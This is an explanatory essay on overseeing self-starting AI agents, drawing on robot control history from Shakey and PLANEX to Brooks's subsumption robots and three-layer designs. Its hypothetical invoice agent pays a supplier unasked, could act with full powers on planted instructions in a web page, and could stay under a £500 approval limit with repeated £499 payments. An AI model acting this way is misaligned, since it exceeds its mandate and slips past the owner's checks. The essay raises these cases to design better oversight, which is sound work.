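# Overseeing AI agents that start their own work: what robot control has taught

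## What changes when an AI system starts its own work

Oversight of an AI system consists of the ways people authorise, watch, correct and stop it. Most of these date from prompt-driven systems, which act only in reply to a person's current request. An always-on agent keeps information from one stretch of work to the next, starts running repeatedly without a new request, and may decide for itself what to do, often with nobody at the screen. Robot builders dealt with machines of this sort long before language models existed, and their designs and failures are the closest thing builders of always-on agents have to past experience.

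### Agents and runs

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model joined to a program, called a harness, that turns some of that text into actions. Joshi (2026) explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in the reply, sends back the results and repeats the cycle. The actions go through tools, such as a program that searches a mailbox or one that submits a bank transfer. According to the developer documentation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the cycle repeats until the model produces a reply that calls no tool, and that reply is the answer. A quick question may take one or two rounds, while a large job may take dozens.

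Always-on agents use the same loop. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) points out that the name is a little misleading, because such an agent is asleep most of the time. When an event wakes it, it works, saves a record of what happened, and goes back to sleep. Each stretch of work is called a run.

Suppose a small firm hands its invoices to an agent of this kind, which can read the firm's mail and pay its suppliers. A wake timer (a schedule that starts a run) is set to every 30 minutes, so the agent runs 48 times a day, or 336 times a week. If people are in the office eight hours a day, five days a week, 80 of those weekly runs happen during office hours and the other 256 happen when nobody is at work.

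### Four ways for work to begin

The owner of the firm might type an instruction to pay the printer's bill, in which case a request starts the work. If the owner has told the agent to enter every incoming invoice in the ledger, an outside event starts it, namely the arrival of an invoice. If the owner has told the agent to pay the rent on the first of each month, a schedule starts it. And sometimes the agent wakes, reads the mail, finds a supplier threatening to halt deliveries over an unpaid bill, and concludes that it should pay. In that case the agent's own judgement starts the work, and no person ever picked out that task.

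The owner chose only when the timer would wake the agent, and the agent itself decided to make the payment. Because a timer started the run, it is easy to mistake the payment for a scheduled one.

Researchers draw these lines in slightly different places. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work triggered by a user's request from work triggered by an external event or the agent's own review of the situation. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, group schedules and predefined events in a middle class. Their top class is for agents that follow events continuously, weigh whether speaking up is worth the interruption, and can choose to stay silent. They found no clear sign of such weighing in the public documentation of five deployed coding agents. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes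 Agency*, likewise observes that something outside the agent activates most current systems, however long they then work. The pattern extends beyond language models. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), on software that helps people explore data, reports that most of the agents it covers become active only on an external trigger.

The invoice agent shows why self-initiating systems shouldn't be left for later on the grounds that they seem rare. A timer and a loose instruction, such as "keep our suppliers happy", are enough to let an agent decide whether to start work, even if it has no good way to decide.

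### What a prompt brings with it

A request provides a fair amount of safety that nobody had to design. An owner might ask an agent at 11 a.m. to pay a printer £1,800 for brochures. Or the agent might start the same payment itself at 3 a.m., after reading a reminder in the mail. The model, the tools and the amount are the same in both cases.

When the owner starts the invoice agent at 11 a.m., it has fresh permission. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) treats actively starting a task as expressing a preference, so on-demand use needs no separate permission for the agent to be active, but background activity does. The paper also gives users a distinct "initiation preference", under which an agent may remain available but may not begin anything unasked. When the agent starts work itself at 3 a.m., it has only a standing mandate, a lasting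 and revocable permission to act within stated limits, which the owner may have granted months ago. Such permissions can become outdated. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored credential that keeps granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. For the firm, that could be bank access that the owner intended only for the rush at the end of the tax year.

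From a request, the agent also learns what the owner currently wants. At night it has to infer this from old instructions and its own notes, and Ding and colleagues warn that a summary from months back can override fresh evidence because a search of the agent's memory ranks it higher. Suppose the owner wrote in April that the printer should always be paid promptly, and last week disputed the brochures by phone. The agent has the April note but no record of the call. An owner typing the request at 11 a.m. would have remembered the dispute and probably not typed it. That check, by someone who knows things that are not in the mailbox, is lost when the agent starts the payment itself.

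When an agent starts its own work, there may also be nobody at the keyboard to answer its questions. If the bank details on an invoice differ from last time, an agent working with someone present can ask about them. Joshi sorts an agent's work into watched and unwatched turns. A turn runs from the message that starts work until the harness hands back control. In an unwatched turn, a request for approval waits forever. The obvious fixes have drawbacks. If the harness gives unwatched work the widest permissions, a scheduled task that reads a page with planted instructions can act on them with full powers. If the harness refuses whatever would normally need a question, the agent can do only what somebody has written a rule for. Joshi also describes a less obvious mistake, in which the harness marks a whole conversation as watched because a person once wrote in it. Work done at 3 a.m. then runs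 with the authority of someone who left hours earlier. Joshi recommends deciding afresh for each turn whether it is watched, but grades this rule "Believed", one level below "Tested".

Last, a prompted task has a natural end: the agent pays the bill and reports to its owner. In the usual design, as Ding and colleagues explain, the agent then resets, so a designer can reason about safety one task at a time. If the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised, the agent is behaving well. Each run of an always-on agent ends too, but the job continues. If the 3 a.m. transfer goes through but the agent fails to save a record of it, the agent will find the same apparently unpaid invoice in each of eleven further runs before the office opens at nine.

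These losses come by degrees, as initiative moves from the person to the agent:

| How the work begins | Permission | Goal | Person present | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Fresh, for this job | Stated now | Usually | The agent's reply |
| Outside event | Older, for a type of event | Fixed earlier by a rule | By chance | Completion of the response to that event |
| Schedule | Older, for a named job | Fixed earlier, possibly out of date | By chance | Completion of the job, until the next date |
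| Agent's own judgement | Older and general | Inferred by the agent | By chance | None beyond the end of the run |

The 3 a.m. payment may still have been a good one, since the bill may have been due and the owner may wake up pleased. But somebody now has to build the checks that a person's request used to provide automatically.

### Autonomy is not initiative

Bui and Evangelopoulos distinguish two properties that discussions of AI agents often conflate. Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, while proactivity, or initiative, is deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. A coding agent that spends the night rewriting a program because an engineer asked it to has a great deal of autonomy but no initiative. An assistant that notices a double charge on an invoice, unasked, and only leaves a note about it has initiative but hardly any autonomy. Oh and colleagues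 make the same distinction by treating how far an agent goes separately from what triggers it. Whatever the trigger, the agent may prepare material, suggest something for review, or execute without further confirmation.

The difference matters in practice because many familiar controls restrict autonomy but not initiative. If the firm required approval for any payment of £500 or more, the rule would limit the size of each payment the agent could make without approval, but not how often it decided to make one. An agent that made one £499 payment in every run would spend £23,952 a day without needing approval.

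Skill at a task also doesn't guarantee good judgement about starting it. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and harness in simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days each. They scored the agents separately on doing useful work, timing it sensibly, and going exactly as far as the user wanted. The score for useful work correlated only weakly with the other two, at 0.31 for timing and 0.34 for how far to go, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In a separate study with 30 people, trust dropped sharply after the agent misjudged how far to go just once, even when the outcome was correct. That study was small and used scenarios, so it is thin evidence of how people would treat an agent with access to their bank account. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a similar finding from interviews and a survey of software practitioners, who cared whether an action matched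 what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the rules allowed it. It recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, the invoice agent may have the power to pay every supplier when the user hasn't asked it to pay any of them.

### The parts of oversight

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines authorisation as ensuring that an agent acts with a mandate from a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. It reserves the word oversight for keeping the agent's activity visible enough that responsible people can interpret it and intervene. In the wider sense, oversight includes both and has four parts: authorising work beforehand, monitoring it while it happens, reviewing it afterwards, and being able to stop it. The owner who types a request at 11 a.m., watches the agent work and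 reads the result, with a Stop button in reach, covers all four within a minute or two, probably without noticing. But the owner authorised the 3 a.m. payment in the spring and won't review it until nine, and software must do any monitoring or stopping in between.

As AI agents carry out longer chains of actions, people can no longer approve each one, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which recommends combining approval at chosen points with monitoring and review in batches. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) holds that an initial consent screen is not enough either, and that people must be able to withdraw permission in the middle of a task and have the withdrawal take effect.

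Monitoring can stop an irreversible action that a later review could only discover. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that when an agent asks a person about such an action after taking it, this is notification rather than control. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, write that a checkpoint after a payment has gone through records consent too late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that irreversible actions require a way to intervene during execution, such as a confirmation step before any high-impact action. A bank transfer is often hard to reverse, so the owner's review at nine may find a mistake too late to fix it.

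Published work describes records far more often than ways to intervene. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar public sources on agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and means of recovery in 2. They chose sources rich in technical detail and counted only what the public can see, so companies may well have controls that the audit missed. If an agent makes a payment at 3 a.m., a thorough log is mostly useful to the person who reads it at nine, after the money has been sent.

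Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that it is sometimes safest for a machine to stop itself before calling anyone. Dias Ferreira distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for the principal, from shutting it down, which ends its operation. Different parties may hold these powers, as when a vendor runs the agent and the firm holds the mandate. Neither power undoes what the agent has already done, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency switches and rollbacks will always work for agents whose actions are irreversible.

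### Why robots are a useful precedent

A robot that moves among people cannot wait for a request before every action, because someone may shut a door or step into the corridor in the meantime. Robot designers therefore had to decide early on what the machine could do without asking, when it should switch activities, and what it should do if it got into difficulty with no one nearby. Dias Ferreira's history of the subject covers Grey Walter's electromechanical tortoises, which were early demonstrations of adaptive behaviour in a machine, and Rodney Brooks's later robots, whose layers of control linked sensing directly to action. The parallel with AI agents is limited because an email to the invoice agent, unlike an obstacle in a corridor, may contain instructions, including some from people trying to defraud the firm.

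## Robots that planned first and robots that reacted, 1966 to 1991

Early researchers on mobile robots mostly expected a robot to work out a complete plan before it moved. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built robots that made no such plan and responded more or less directly to their sensors. The two approaches gave people different things to inspect and failed in different ways when nobody was close by.

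### Shakey and its model of the world

Between 1966 and 1972 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed a wheeled robot nicknamed Shakey. It carried a television camera, a range-finder and wire "cat-whiskers" that detected bumps, and a large computer controlled it by radio. It had jobs such as pushing a box into the next room. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), who worked on the project, noted that people commonly think such jobs need little intelligence, but that they can require quite complex planning.

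Shakey followed a pattern that roboticists call sense-plan-act. *On Three-Layer Architectures*, which Gat wrote at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the late 1990s, divides the pattern into three parts. The sensing system turns raw readings into a model of the world, the planner uses that model and a goal to produce a plan, and the execution system carries out the plan. Information flows only from sensing to planning to execution. Researchers expected execution to be the easy part, much as running a computer program is easier than writing one, and until about 1985 they put nearly all their effort into planning and modelling.

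Shakey's world model was a collection of statements in formal logic. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), which reprints the project's technical reports, describes an experiment in which the model began with 170 statements. One recorded which room a box was in, and another recorded that a certain doorway was clear. A researcher at a teletype could query the model, for example to list every object in a given room. The model also held an estimate of the error in Shakey's recorded position, and the software increased this estimate after every movement. When the estimate passed a set limit, the robot photographed a landmark such as a door frame and recalculated its position.

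A program called STRIPS did the planning. For each action the robot could take, STRIPS had a list of preconditions, a list of statements to delete from the model and a list of statements to add. To go through a doorway, the robot had to be next to the door, the door had to join its present room to the next one, and the doorway had to be clear on both sides. Going through deleted the statement that the robot was in the old room and added one that it was in the new room. If S is the set of statements before an action, D the statements to delete and A those to add, the planner expects the set afterwards to be

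S′ = (S − D) ∪ A

that is, S without D and with A. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions held when its turn came, and after which the goal was true.

In the experiment, a researcher typed an instruction to block a doorway with box 2. STRIPS produced a five-step plan: go to a door, go through it into a room with unknown contents (the "mystery room"), go to a second door, go through that into the room with the boxes, and push box 2 into place. In the terms used for AI agents, Shakey was prompt-driven, since every job began with somebody's request. But the planner added the subgoal of crossing the mystery room, which the researcher hadn't mentioned.

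### Checking whether the plan still applied

All this planning took place inside the model, which was bound to be wrong somewhere. Munson (1971) therefore concluded, in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must monitor whether its plan is succeeding. Shakey had a separate program for this, PLANEX, which Fikes (1971) describes in detail in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*.

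For each point in a plan, PLANEX worked out the smallest set of statements that had to be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes calls this set a kernel. The calculation runs backwards. The last kernel contains whatever the goal requires. For any earlier step i,

Kᵢ = Rᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the set of statements that step i needs before it can start and Aᵢ is the set that step i will make true. After every action PLANEX looked for the latest kernel that currently held, and carried out the step that followed it. If the last kernel held, the job was done. If none held, PLANEX called STRIPS to find a way back to one of them.

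Fikes illustrates this with an imagined run. The task is to bring three boxes together. B1 and B2 are in the robot's room and B3 is next door, so STRIPS produces this plan:

1. Go to B1.
2. Push B1 to B2.
3. Go into the next room.
4. Go to B3.
5. Push B3 into the first room.
6. Push B3 to B2.

The model has three mistakes. B1 is already next to B2, an unlisted box is in the way, and the door to the next room is shut although the model lists it as open.

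The robot sets off for B1 and bumps into the unlisted box. It backs away, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. The conditions for step 1 still hold, so PLANEX tries it again. This time the robot reaches where B1 should be but touches nothing, so it takes another picture and corrects B1's position. The model now has B1 beside B2, so the kernel before step 3 holds and PLANEX skips step 2. The robot then reaches the door and finds it shut, so no kernel holds any longer. STRIPS works out a detour through a third room to fetch B3, and PLANEX then returns to the original plan at step 6.

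This is a good monitor, and it would be reasonable for builders of AI agents to copy it. An agent that simply works down a list of steps has no comparable way to skip steps that turn out to be unnecessary or repeat one that failed.

PLANEX had two limits that matter for oversight. First, it tested its kernels against the model, which could be out of date. If someone moved a box while the camera was pointing elsewhere, the old statement stayed in the model and PLANEX carried on until an action went wrong. Second, the model influenced where the robot looked. In the experiment with box 2, the robot photographed its path through the mystery room because the model listed that room's contents as unknown. The contents of every other room were listed as known, so there was less reason to check them.

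PLANEX also deliberately ignored any fact the plan did not depend on. This saved a lot of computing, but it meant that no part of the system checked for side effects that people might care about. If pushing B3 had pinned an office door shut, PLANEX would still have reported success as long as B3 ended up next to B2.

SRI had also simplified Shakey's surroundings. The researchers painted the boxes in plain colours, chose floor tiles without visible markings and kept the walls light. Shakey's recoveries show that the method could cope with one or two surprises in a few tidy rooms, which were much simpler than a working office.

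### Chasing the robot

Gat describes two difficulties with sense-plan-act. Planning takes time, and the world may change in the meantime so that the plan no longer fits. Also, when one step has an unexpected result, the robot may carry out the following steps in a situation they were not planned for.

Suppose a robot's plan is to go forward five metres, turn left into a corridor and go forward another ten. The wheels slip, and the robot stops after four metres. It then turns left, as planned, and drives towards a wall. The turn would have been correct at five metres, where the planner expected it. Gat reports that this problem often appeared as "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot after a wrong turn and press its emergency stop button.

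Gat attributes both difficulties to stored information that no longer matches the world. This information includes the world model, the plan, and the marker that records which step comes next, because the marker reflects the planner's expectations about the state of the world at that step. An invoice agent with ten payments to make has the same problem if the third payment fails and the later ones depend on it.

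Shakey doesn't fit Gat's description exactly, because it didn't run its steps blindly. After every action, PLANEX sent information from the world back to the plan. But PLANEX could intervene only between actions, and only based on what was in the model. The checking also took time. Fikes worried that proving all those statements would slow the system down, so he devised a table to avoid testing the same statement twice.

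A researcher in the room can oversee a slow robot by running after it, but a robot that works through the night needs some other way to stop.

### Building a robot from behaviours

In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) set out to build robots "that can survive for days, weeks and months, without human assistance" in complicated, changing surroundings.

The usual design linked its parts in a chain, so a builder needed at least some version of the sensing, modelling, planning and motor control before the robot could do anything. Brooks instead divided the work by what the robot should be able to do, and called the divisions levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it wanders about without hitting things, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. At level 7, the highest, it reasons about how objects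 behave and changes its plans accordingly.

The builder first makes a complete control system for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and then never alters it. Level 1 is a second layer on top of the first, which keeps running. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

Each layer consists of small modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its inputs and the passage of time. A typical module waits for a message, makes a calculation, sends out the result and goes back to waiting. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written. The modules send messages along connections that Brooks called wires. They share no memory, no central program directs them, and nothing confirms that a message has arrived. Messages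 often got lost, but a lost sonar reading does little harm if another one follows shortly.

A higher layer takes control by interfering with a lower layer's wires in two ways. Inhibition uses a signal on an extra wire to block a module's output messages for a fixed time. Suppression blocks a module's usual input messages for a fixed time and replaces them with the higher layer's own. Because both effects wear off, a higher layer automatically loses control when it stops sending signals.

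The part that Brooks built, which covered levels 0 and 1 and some of level 2, had no central model. The nearest thing to one was a map of nearby obstacles, centred on the robot and made from the latest sonar readings. But Brooks listed map-making and route-planning at level 3 in the 1986 paper, and even called map-making crucial, so he did not reject maps and plans altogether.

### A wandering robot meets a chair

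At level 0, the Sonar module maps obstacles using a ring of twelve sensors. The Feelforce module treats each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, then adds up these forces. If the total force is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to the Turn module, which turns the robot and passes the command on to the Forward module. Meanwhile, the Collide module sends Forward a halt message whenever the map shows something straight ahead. With this layer alone, the robot finds an open space and stays there until something approaches. Brooks found that two people could herd it almost anywhere, even through doors.

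Level 1 adds two more modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander produces a new heading about every ten seconds. Avoid treats that heading as a pull on the robot, combines it with the pushes from Feelforce, and sends Turn the result, which suppresses Runaway's command there.

Suppose Wander produces a heading due north, with a pull of 1. (The strengths here are invented for illustration.) A chair one metre away to the north-east pushes the robot south-west with a force of 0.5, or about 0.35 south and 0.35 west. The pull and push add up to 0.65 north and 0.35 west, so the robot heads about 29 degrees west of north and leaves the chair on its right. If the chair were two metres away, the push would be a quarter as strong and the robot would swerve by less than 6 degrees.

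If someone then steps directly in front of the robot, Collide sends its halt message. Level 1 has no wire that can block this message, so the robot stops, whatever heading Wander last produced. Feelforce registers a strong push from the front, and the next command from Avoid turns the robot aside. If Wander broke down, Avoid would have no heading and would send nothing. The suppression would then lapse, and Runaway would steer the robot away from the person on its own. No module ever identifies the chair or the person, or predicts where either will be next.

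Higher layers could also switch off protection below them. Brooks (1985), an earlier memo with the same title, describes a level 2 module that takes over the motors so that the robot can get steady sensor readings. The module blocks several signals in the lower layers, and for two seconds the robot cannot avoid anything that approaches. Another module blocks the collision reflex while the robot turns on the spot. Brooks had tried this version only in simulation, but the problem is general. Shakey had a similar weakness. It would not normally move while a whisker was touching something, but its software could override that reflex. The bottom layer never stops running, but this is less reassuring if its messages don't always reach the motors.

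### Fast robots and a forgetful can collector

By early 1986 the real robot had spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a computer room. Brooks reported no collisions with fixed or moving obstacles, but noted that the moving ones were deliberately slow. The robot's total running time was far short of weeks, and most of the computing happened on a machine it didn't carry.

The robot had some ability to get itself out of trouble. A sonar error could lead it to choose a destination on the far side of a wall, and it would then drive up to the wall and get stuck. Another module, Whenlook, monitored how long the robot had been idle and, after a few seconds, started a search for a new corridor to follow without a person asking for it. This is an early and very simple case of a timer starting a machine on a new task.

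Gat recalls that robots with Brooks's subsumption architecture were moving quickly around the laboratory while the planning robots were still computing their plans. He remarks drily that this looked like a breakthrough to people who equated speed with intelligence. The high point was Herbert, a robot that found and collected soda cans in an office. Gat calls its abilities impressive even by the standards of the late 1990s, and no later subsumption robot had matched it. But Herbert was very unreliable, and Gat found no record that it had ever completed the whole job without a fault.

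It is unclear how much of this was due to the architecture. Gat compares Herbert with Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989 that carried foam cups to a light bulb and ran dozens of trials without failing. Tooth also had layers, but its higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding them. However, Tooth had a much easier job, as Gat admits, and couldn't do any other without being reprogrammed. Gat had also designed a competing architecture, so the comparison isn't neutral.

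Hartley and Pipitone provided better evidence in 1991 because they had tried to build a controller using Brooks's method and could report the problems. Their main complaint, which Gat quotes at length, was that the layers were not modular. A higher layer interfered with the inner workings of those below, so nobody could design it separately, and even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller. This is a serious objection because Brooks's method depended on finishing each layer and leaving it alone.

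Brooks's remedy was to let behaviours communicate through the world, with one behaviour changing something and another responding to the change. Hartley and Pipitone found that this seldom helped, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. A robot standing in front of a can may have just found it or just delivered it, and its sensors may register the same thing either way, but its next action should depend on which of the two it has done.

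They also found the ranking of layers somewhat artificial. Sometimes it was impossible to say which of two behaviours was the higher one, and sometimes the lower should have overridden the higher. This may be the most useful point for oversight. A reflex that stops the robot when a person is in its path is about as low-level as behaviour gets, and it should override any errand. But in Brooks's scheme, higher layers could interrupt lower ones, not the other way around.

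### Does a robot need a model at all?

By 1990, according to Gat, Brooks had gone further and rejected symbolic representation in general, meaning stored statements like those in Shakey's model. The 1986 paper already contained parts of the argument. Complicated behaviour need not come from a complicated control system, because it may reflect complicated surroundings. Sensors often disagree, so a designer can let each layer use the readings that suit it instead of forcing them all into one description. A robot that tracks its position on a fixed grid also accumulates large errors, as Shakey did, which is why it photographed door frames. The slogan for this view was "The world is its own best model", since a stored model can go out of date.

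In 1991 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected to this approach as an account of human intelligence. Gat treats that as a separate dispute from Hartley and Pipitone's complaints about engineering. But one can doubt the slogan without settling anything about human minds.

 

Gat gives the example of a sonar pulse that glances off a smooth wall and never returns. A purely reactive robot may then drive into a wall it detected a moment earlier. It would do better to remember the wall and assume it was still there. A machine that uses only its current readings has trouble with anything out of sight, in the past or in the future. Even Brooks's robot stored a little information. One of its level 2 modules kept a running total of the robot's movements so that the robot could tell when it had reached its destination.

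The invoice agent has the same choice. It can rely on its own note that a bill is unpaid or check the bank's list of payments. Checking the bank each time would prevent the repeated payments that follow when the agent fails to save a record. But if the bank's list is a few hours behind, it is like a bad sonar reading, and the agent's note of what it did last night would be the better guide.

### What a person could inspect

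Someone in charge of Shakey could read the plan and object to it before the robot moved, when there was nothing to undo. The steps named the rooms, the doors and the box, and the reader could query the model to check the assumptions behind the plan.

Reading the plan did not tell a person exactly what Shakey would do. The model behind the plan might be out of date, and the steps were coarse, since a single "push" action included its own route-finding around obstacles. PLANEX could also change the plan along the way. In the script for the box 2 experiment, which SRI later carried out and filmed, the researchers put an unlisted box in front of the second door. Nilsson explains that PLANEX then finds another version of the same general plan and sends Shakey through the room that houses the computer. A person who had approved the original five steps would not have approved entering that room.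 This hardly mattered in a laboratory, but anyone who approves an agent's plan in advance has to decide whether the approval covers substitutes.

A subsumption robot had no list of planned steps for a person to read. Brooks explains in *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* that such a system has no planning module, but that an observer can see planning in the system as a whole. The wiring diagram still showed which signals could block which others, and Brooks's simulator displayed the state of the robot and its modules as they ran. A person could use these to work out why the robot had just turned left, but not to predict where it would be in ten minutes.

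A person could check the robot's rules in advance, such as the one that halts it when something is straight ahead. To check that rule, they had to trace every wire that could block the halt message and then walk in front of the robot, preferably many times. This kind of oversight doesn't depend on an up-to-date model of the world, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to test. Around 1990, at least three research groups, working more or less independently, kept both the planner and the fast reactions and put a third program between them.

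## Three-layer robot control, 1987 to 1998

Most designers called the middle layer a sequencer. It chooses which fast reaction to run and switches to another when that one finishes or fails. A controller below it links the sensors to the motors, and a deliberator above it does the slow work, mainly planning. *Issues on building software for hardware agents* (Hexmoor and Kortenkamp, 1995) described a "surprising consensus" on this three-layer architecture among the few researchers who applied AI to robots.

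### Why two layers were not enough

Tooth collected cups reliably, but it couldn't accept new jobs as a planning robot could. Planning robots, however, couldn't keep up with changes in their surroundings. Connecting a planner directly to a set of reactions doesn't combine these strengths well, and *Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture* (Elsaesser and Slack, 1993) explains why. A planner like Shakey's shows that a goal is reachable by listing every change of state on the way. It can't do this for "keep walking until you reach the door" because the number of steps isn't fixed. Planners therefore treated "move to the door" as a single step, and some other program had to turn that step into movement.

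James Firby designed the most influential program of this kind. *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) proposed reactive action packages, or RAPs, each of which pursues one goal and competes with the others while the robot is running. A RAP contains a test for success and one or more methods, each marked with the circumstances it suits. Elsaesser and Slack give a RAP for opening a door. If the door is unlocked, the robot grasps the handle, turns the knob and pulls. If it is locked, the robot picks up a sledgehammer and pounds the door until it is no longer closed, so the RAP doesn't have to predict the number of blows. The system is quick because it takes its methods from a library and never searches for new ones. If the library has nothing for the task, the system reports a failure. A person can also read the library before the robot starts, which is worth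 doing because permission to open doors includes permission to use the sledgehammer.

According to Gat, Firby's 1989 thesis contains the earliest description of the full three-layer design. The three groups based their sequencers on different systems. Jonathan Connell, who had worked on the can-collecting robot Herbert, based his on subsumption. Peter Bonasso's group first used a different language and later adopted RAPs. Gat's system, ATLANTIS, used a modified form of RAPs from the start.

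The agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the systems share an origin. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) says that its system, 3T, grew out of the same work as ATLANTIS. Connell's system is more convincing evidence, because Connell came from Brooks's side of the argument and still put a planner in the top layer.

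### What each layer may store

Gat thinks there is a good reason for having exactly three layers. Robots like Shakey relied on stored information that could go out of date, and robots like Brooks's stored too little. So Gat groups programs by what they need to store, and gives each group its own layer and rules. Bonasso and colleagues give the typical times below for one cycle of each layer in 3T.

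| Layer | What it stores | Time per cycle | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Nothing, or information that soon expires | Milliseconds | Each calculation must finish within a short, fixed time |
| Sequencer | Memory of the past | Tenths of a second | No searching and no predicting |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Seconds to tens of seconds | Must run separately, so that nothing waits for it |

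The controller may store information for filtering out bad sensor readings. Anything else it stores should expire after a fixed time, so that the robot acts on wrong information only briefly. Stored values also shouldn't make the controller's output change abruptly. When the robot needs an abrupt change, such as from following a wall to going through a door, the sequencer makes it.

Gat's robot Alfred, for example, followed walls using a sonar that pointed sideways. If it turned slightly too far towards a smooth wall, the sonar lost the echo and the wall suddenly seemed far away. A simple controller would then have turned further towards the wall until the robot hit it. Alfred's controller therefore ignored any reading much longer than the last good one and steered by its last good heading. If the robot travelled two metres without a good reading, it stopped.

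The sequencer may keep long records, such as which doors the robot has already tried. It must not search through possible plans, because the situation could change before the search ends. The deliberator may use any method, provided it runs as a separate process. The controller may switch between several behaviours before a plan is ready.

"Fast" and "slow" here are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. Gat points out that in a slow enough world the controller itself could contain a planner. The invoice agent's world is fairly slow, since bills are rarely due within a minute. A language model that takes 30 seconds to think may therefore be fast enough to do all three jobs. The expiry rule still applies, so a note reading "bank details confirmed" should have a date after which the agent stops relying on it.

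### Detecting failures

Gat's other rule for the controller is that its programs should fail cognizantly, meaning they should detect any failure to do what their designer built them to do. Gat (1992), in *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, takes the idea from Firby and argues that it is much easier to write a navigation program that detects its failures than one that never fails. Gat also argues that once a program detects a failure, another part of the system can respond, which makes it possible to build a reliable robot from unreliable methods.

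An invented example shows how much depends on noticing failures. Suppose a robot has three ways to dock, each of which independently fails one time in five. If the robot notices every failure and tries the next method, all three fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If it misses one failure in 20, each attempt has a 1% chance of failing silently, after which the robot carries on as if it had docked. Over up to three attempts, the chance of a silent failure is about 1.2%, and the chance that the robot notices all three failures and reports a problem is about 0.7%. Adding two more methods would nearly eliminate the reported failures but leave the silent ones at about 1.2%. Beyond a certain point, improving detection therefore helps more than adding backups.

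The sum also assumes that the failures are unrelated, but a flat battery would make every method fail at once. A component can check only whether it has done its own job. If the invoice agent's payment tool reports that a transfer went through, the tool has done its job, even if the agent chose the wrong supplier.

Designers disagreed about whether to label outcomes as failures. Some sequencing languages, including one that Gat later wrote, treat any result of an action other than the expected one as a failure. RAPs instead list several possible outcomes. Bonasso and colleagues preferred the RAP approach because the line between success and failure becomes fuzzy in complex tasks.

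### One failure on its way up

Bonasso and colleagues describe a simulated robot that does repairs on the outside of a space station. A supervisor on the ground gives it a list of jobs, and the planner produces a plan for the day. One task in the plan is to attach the robot to the structure near a camera.

The sequencer finds a RAP for attaching and switches on the skills it needs, which are what 3T calls its controller programs. Special skills called events signal when a condition becomes true, such as when the robot has docked. If the attachment point is broken, the robot detects this only when it tries to attach. The RAP then looks up a list of alternatives, selects one and moves the robot there.

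The planner didn't have to solve this problem, but it adjusts the schedule for later sites to account for the delay. Sometimes the new attachment point is also convenient for the next repair, so the planner drops a move the robot no longer needs. If an arm fails, the sequencer substitutes another and the planner reassigns the later tasks. After a more serious fault, the planner abandons all the work at that site. After enough faults, it abandons the whole plan and sends the robot back to its docking station.

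The docking station is a safe state, a condition the robot can hold without harm until people respond. Most faults don't send the robot there, because each layer passes upward only the problems it can't handle. Users could break fixtures, joints and grippers while the simulation was running, so it was a real test of the logic, though not of the hardware. The planner and RAPs later ran almost unchanged on a pair of real arms. On another 3T robot, which navigated an office building, the planner checked whether a detour around a blocked hallway would make the robot miss a deadline. If so, the robot could give up the errand at once and return to report the failure.

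Elsaesser and Slack's planner, which 3T used, could also predict some failures. When an observation differed from what the plan assumed, the planner rechecked the conditions for all the later steps. If it found a problem, it removed the smallest group of steps that depended on the failed one and replanned only those.

### Alfred's safety rule

Alfred was a cylinder twelve inches across with a ring of twelve sonars. The front sonars covered a near zone and a far zone, and the robot detected collisions by monitoring the current in its motor. One piece of the controller, which Gat prints in full, was always running. It went through these cases in order and acted on the first that applied:

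1. After a collision while moving forward, back up slowly for a few seconds.
2. After a collision while moving backward, stop for a few seconds.
3. If there is an obstacle in the near zone, stop.
4. If there is an obstacle in the far zone, set the speed to slow.
5. If there are no obstacles, gradually increase the speed to a maximum.

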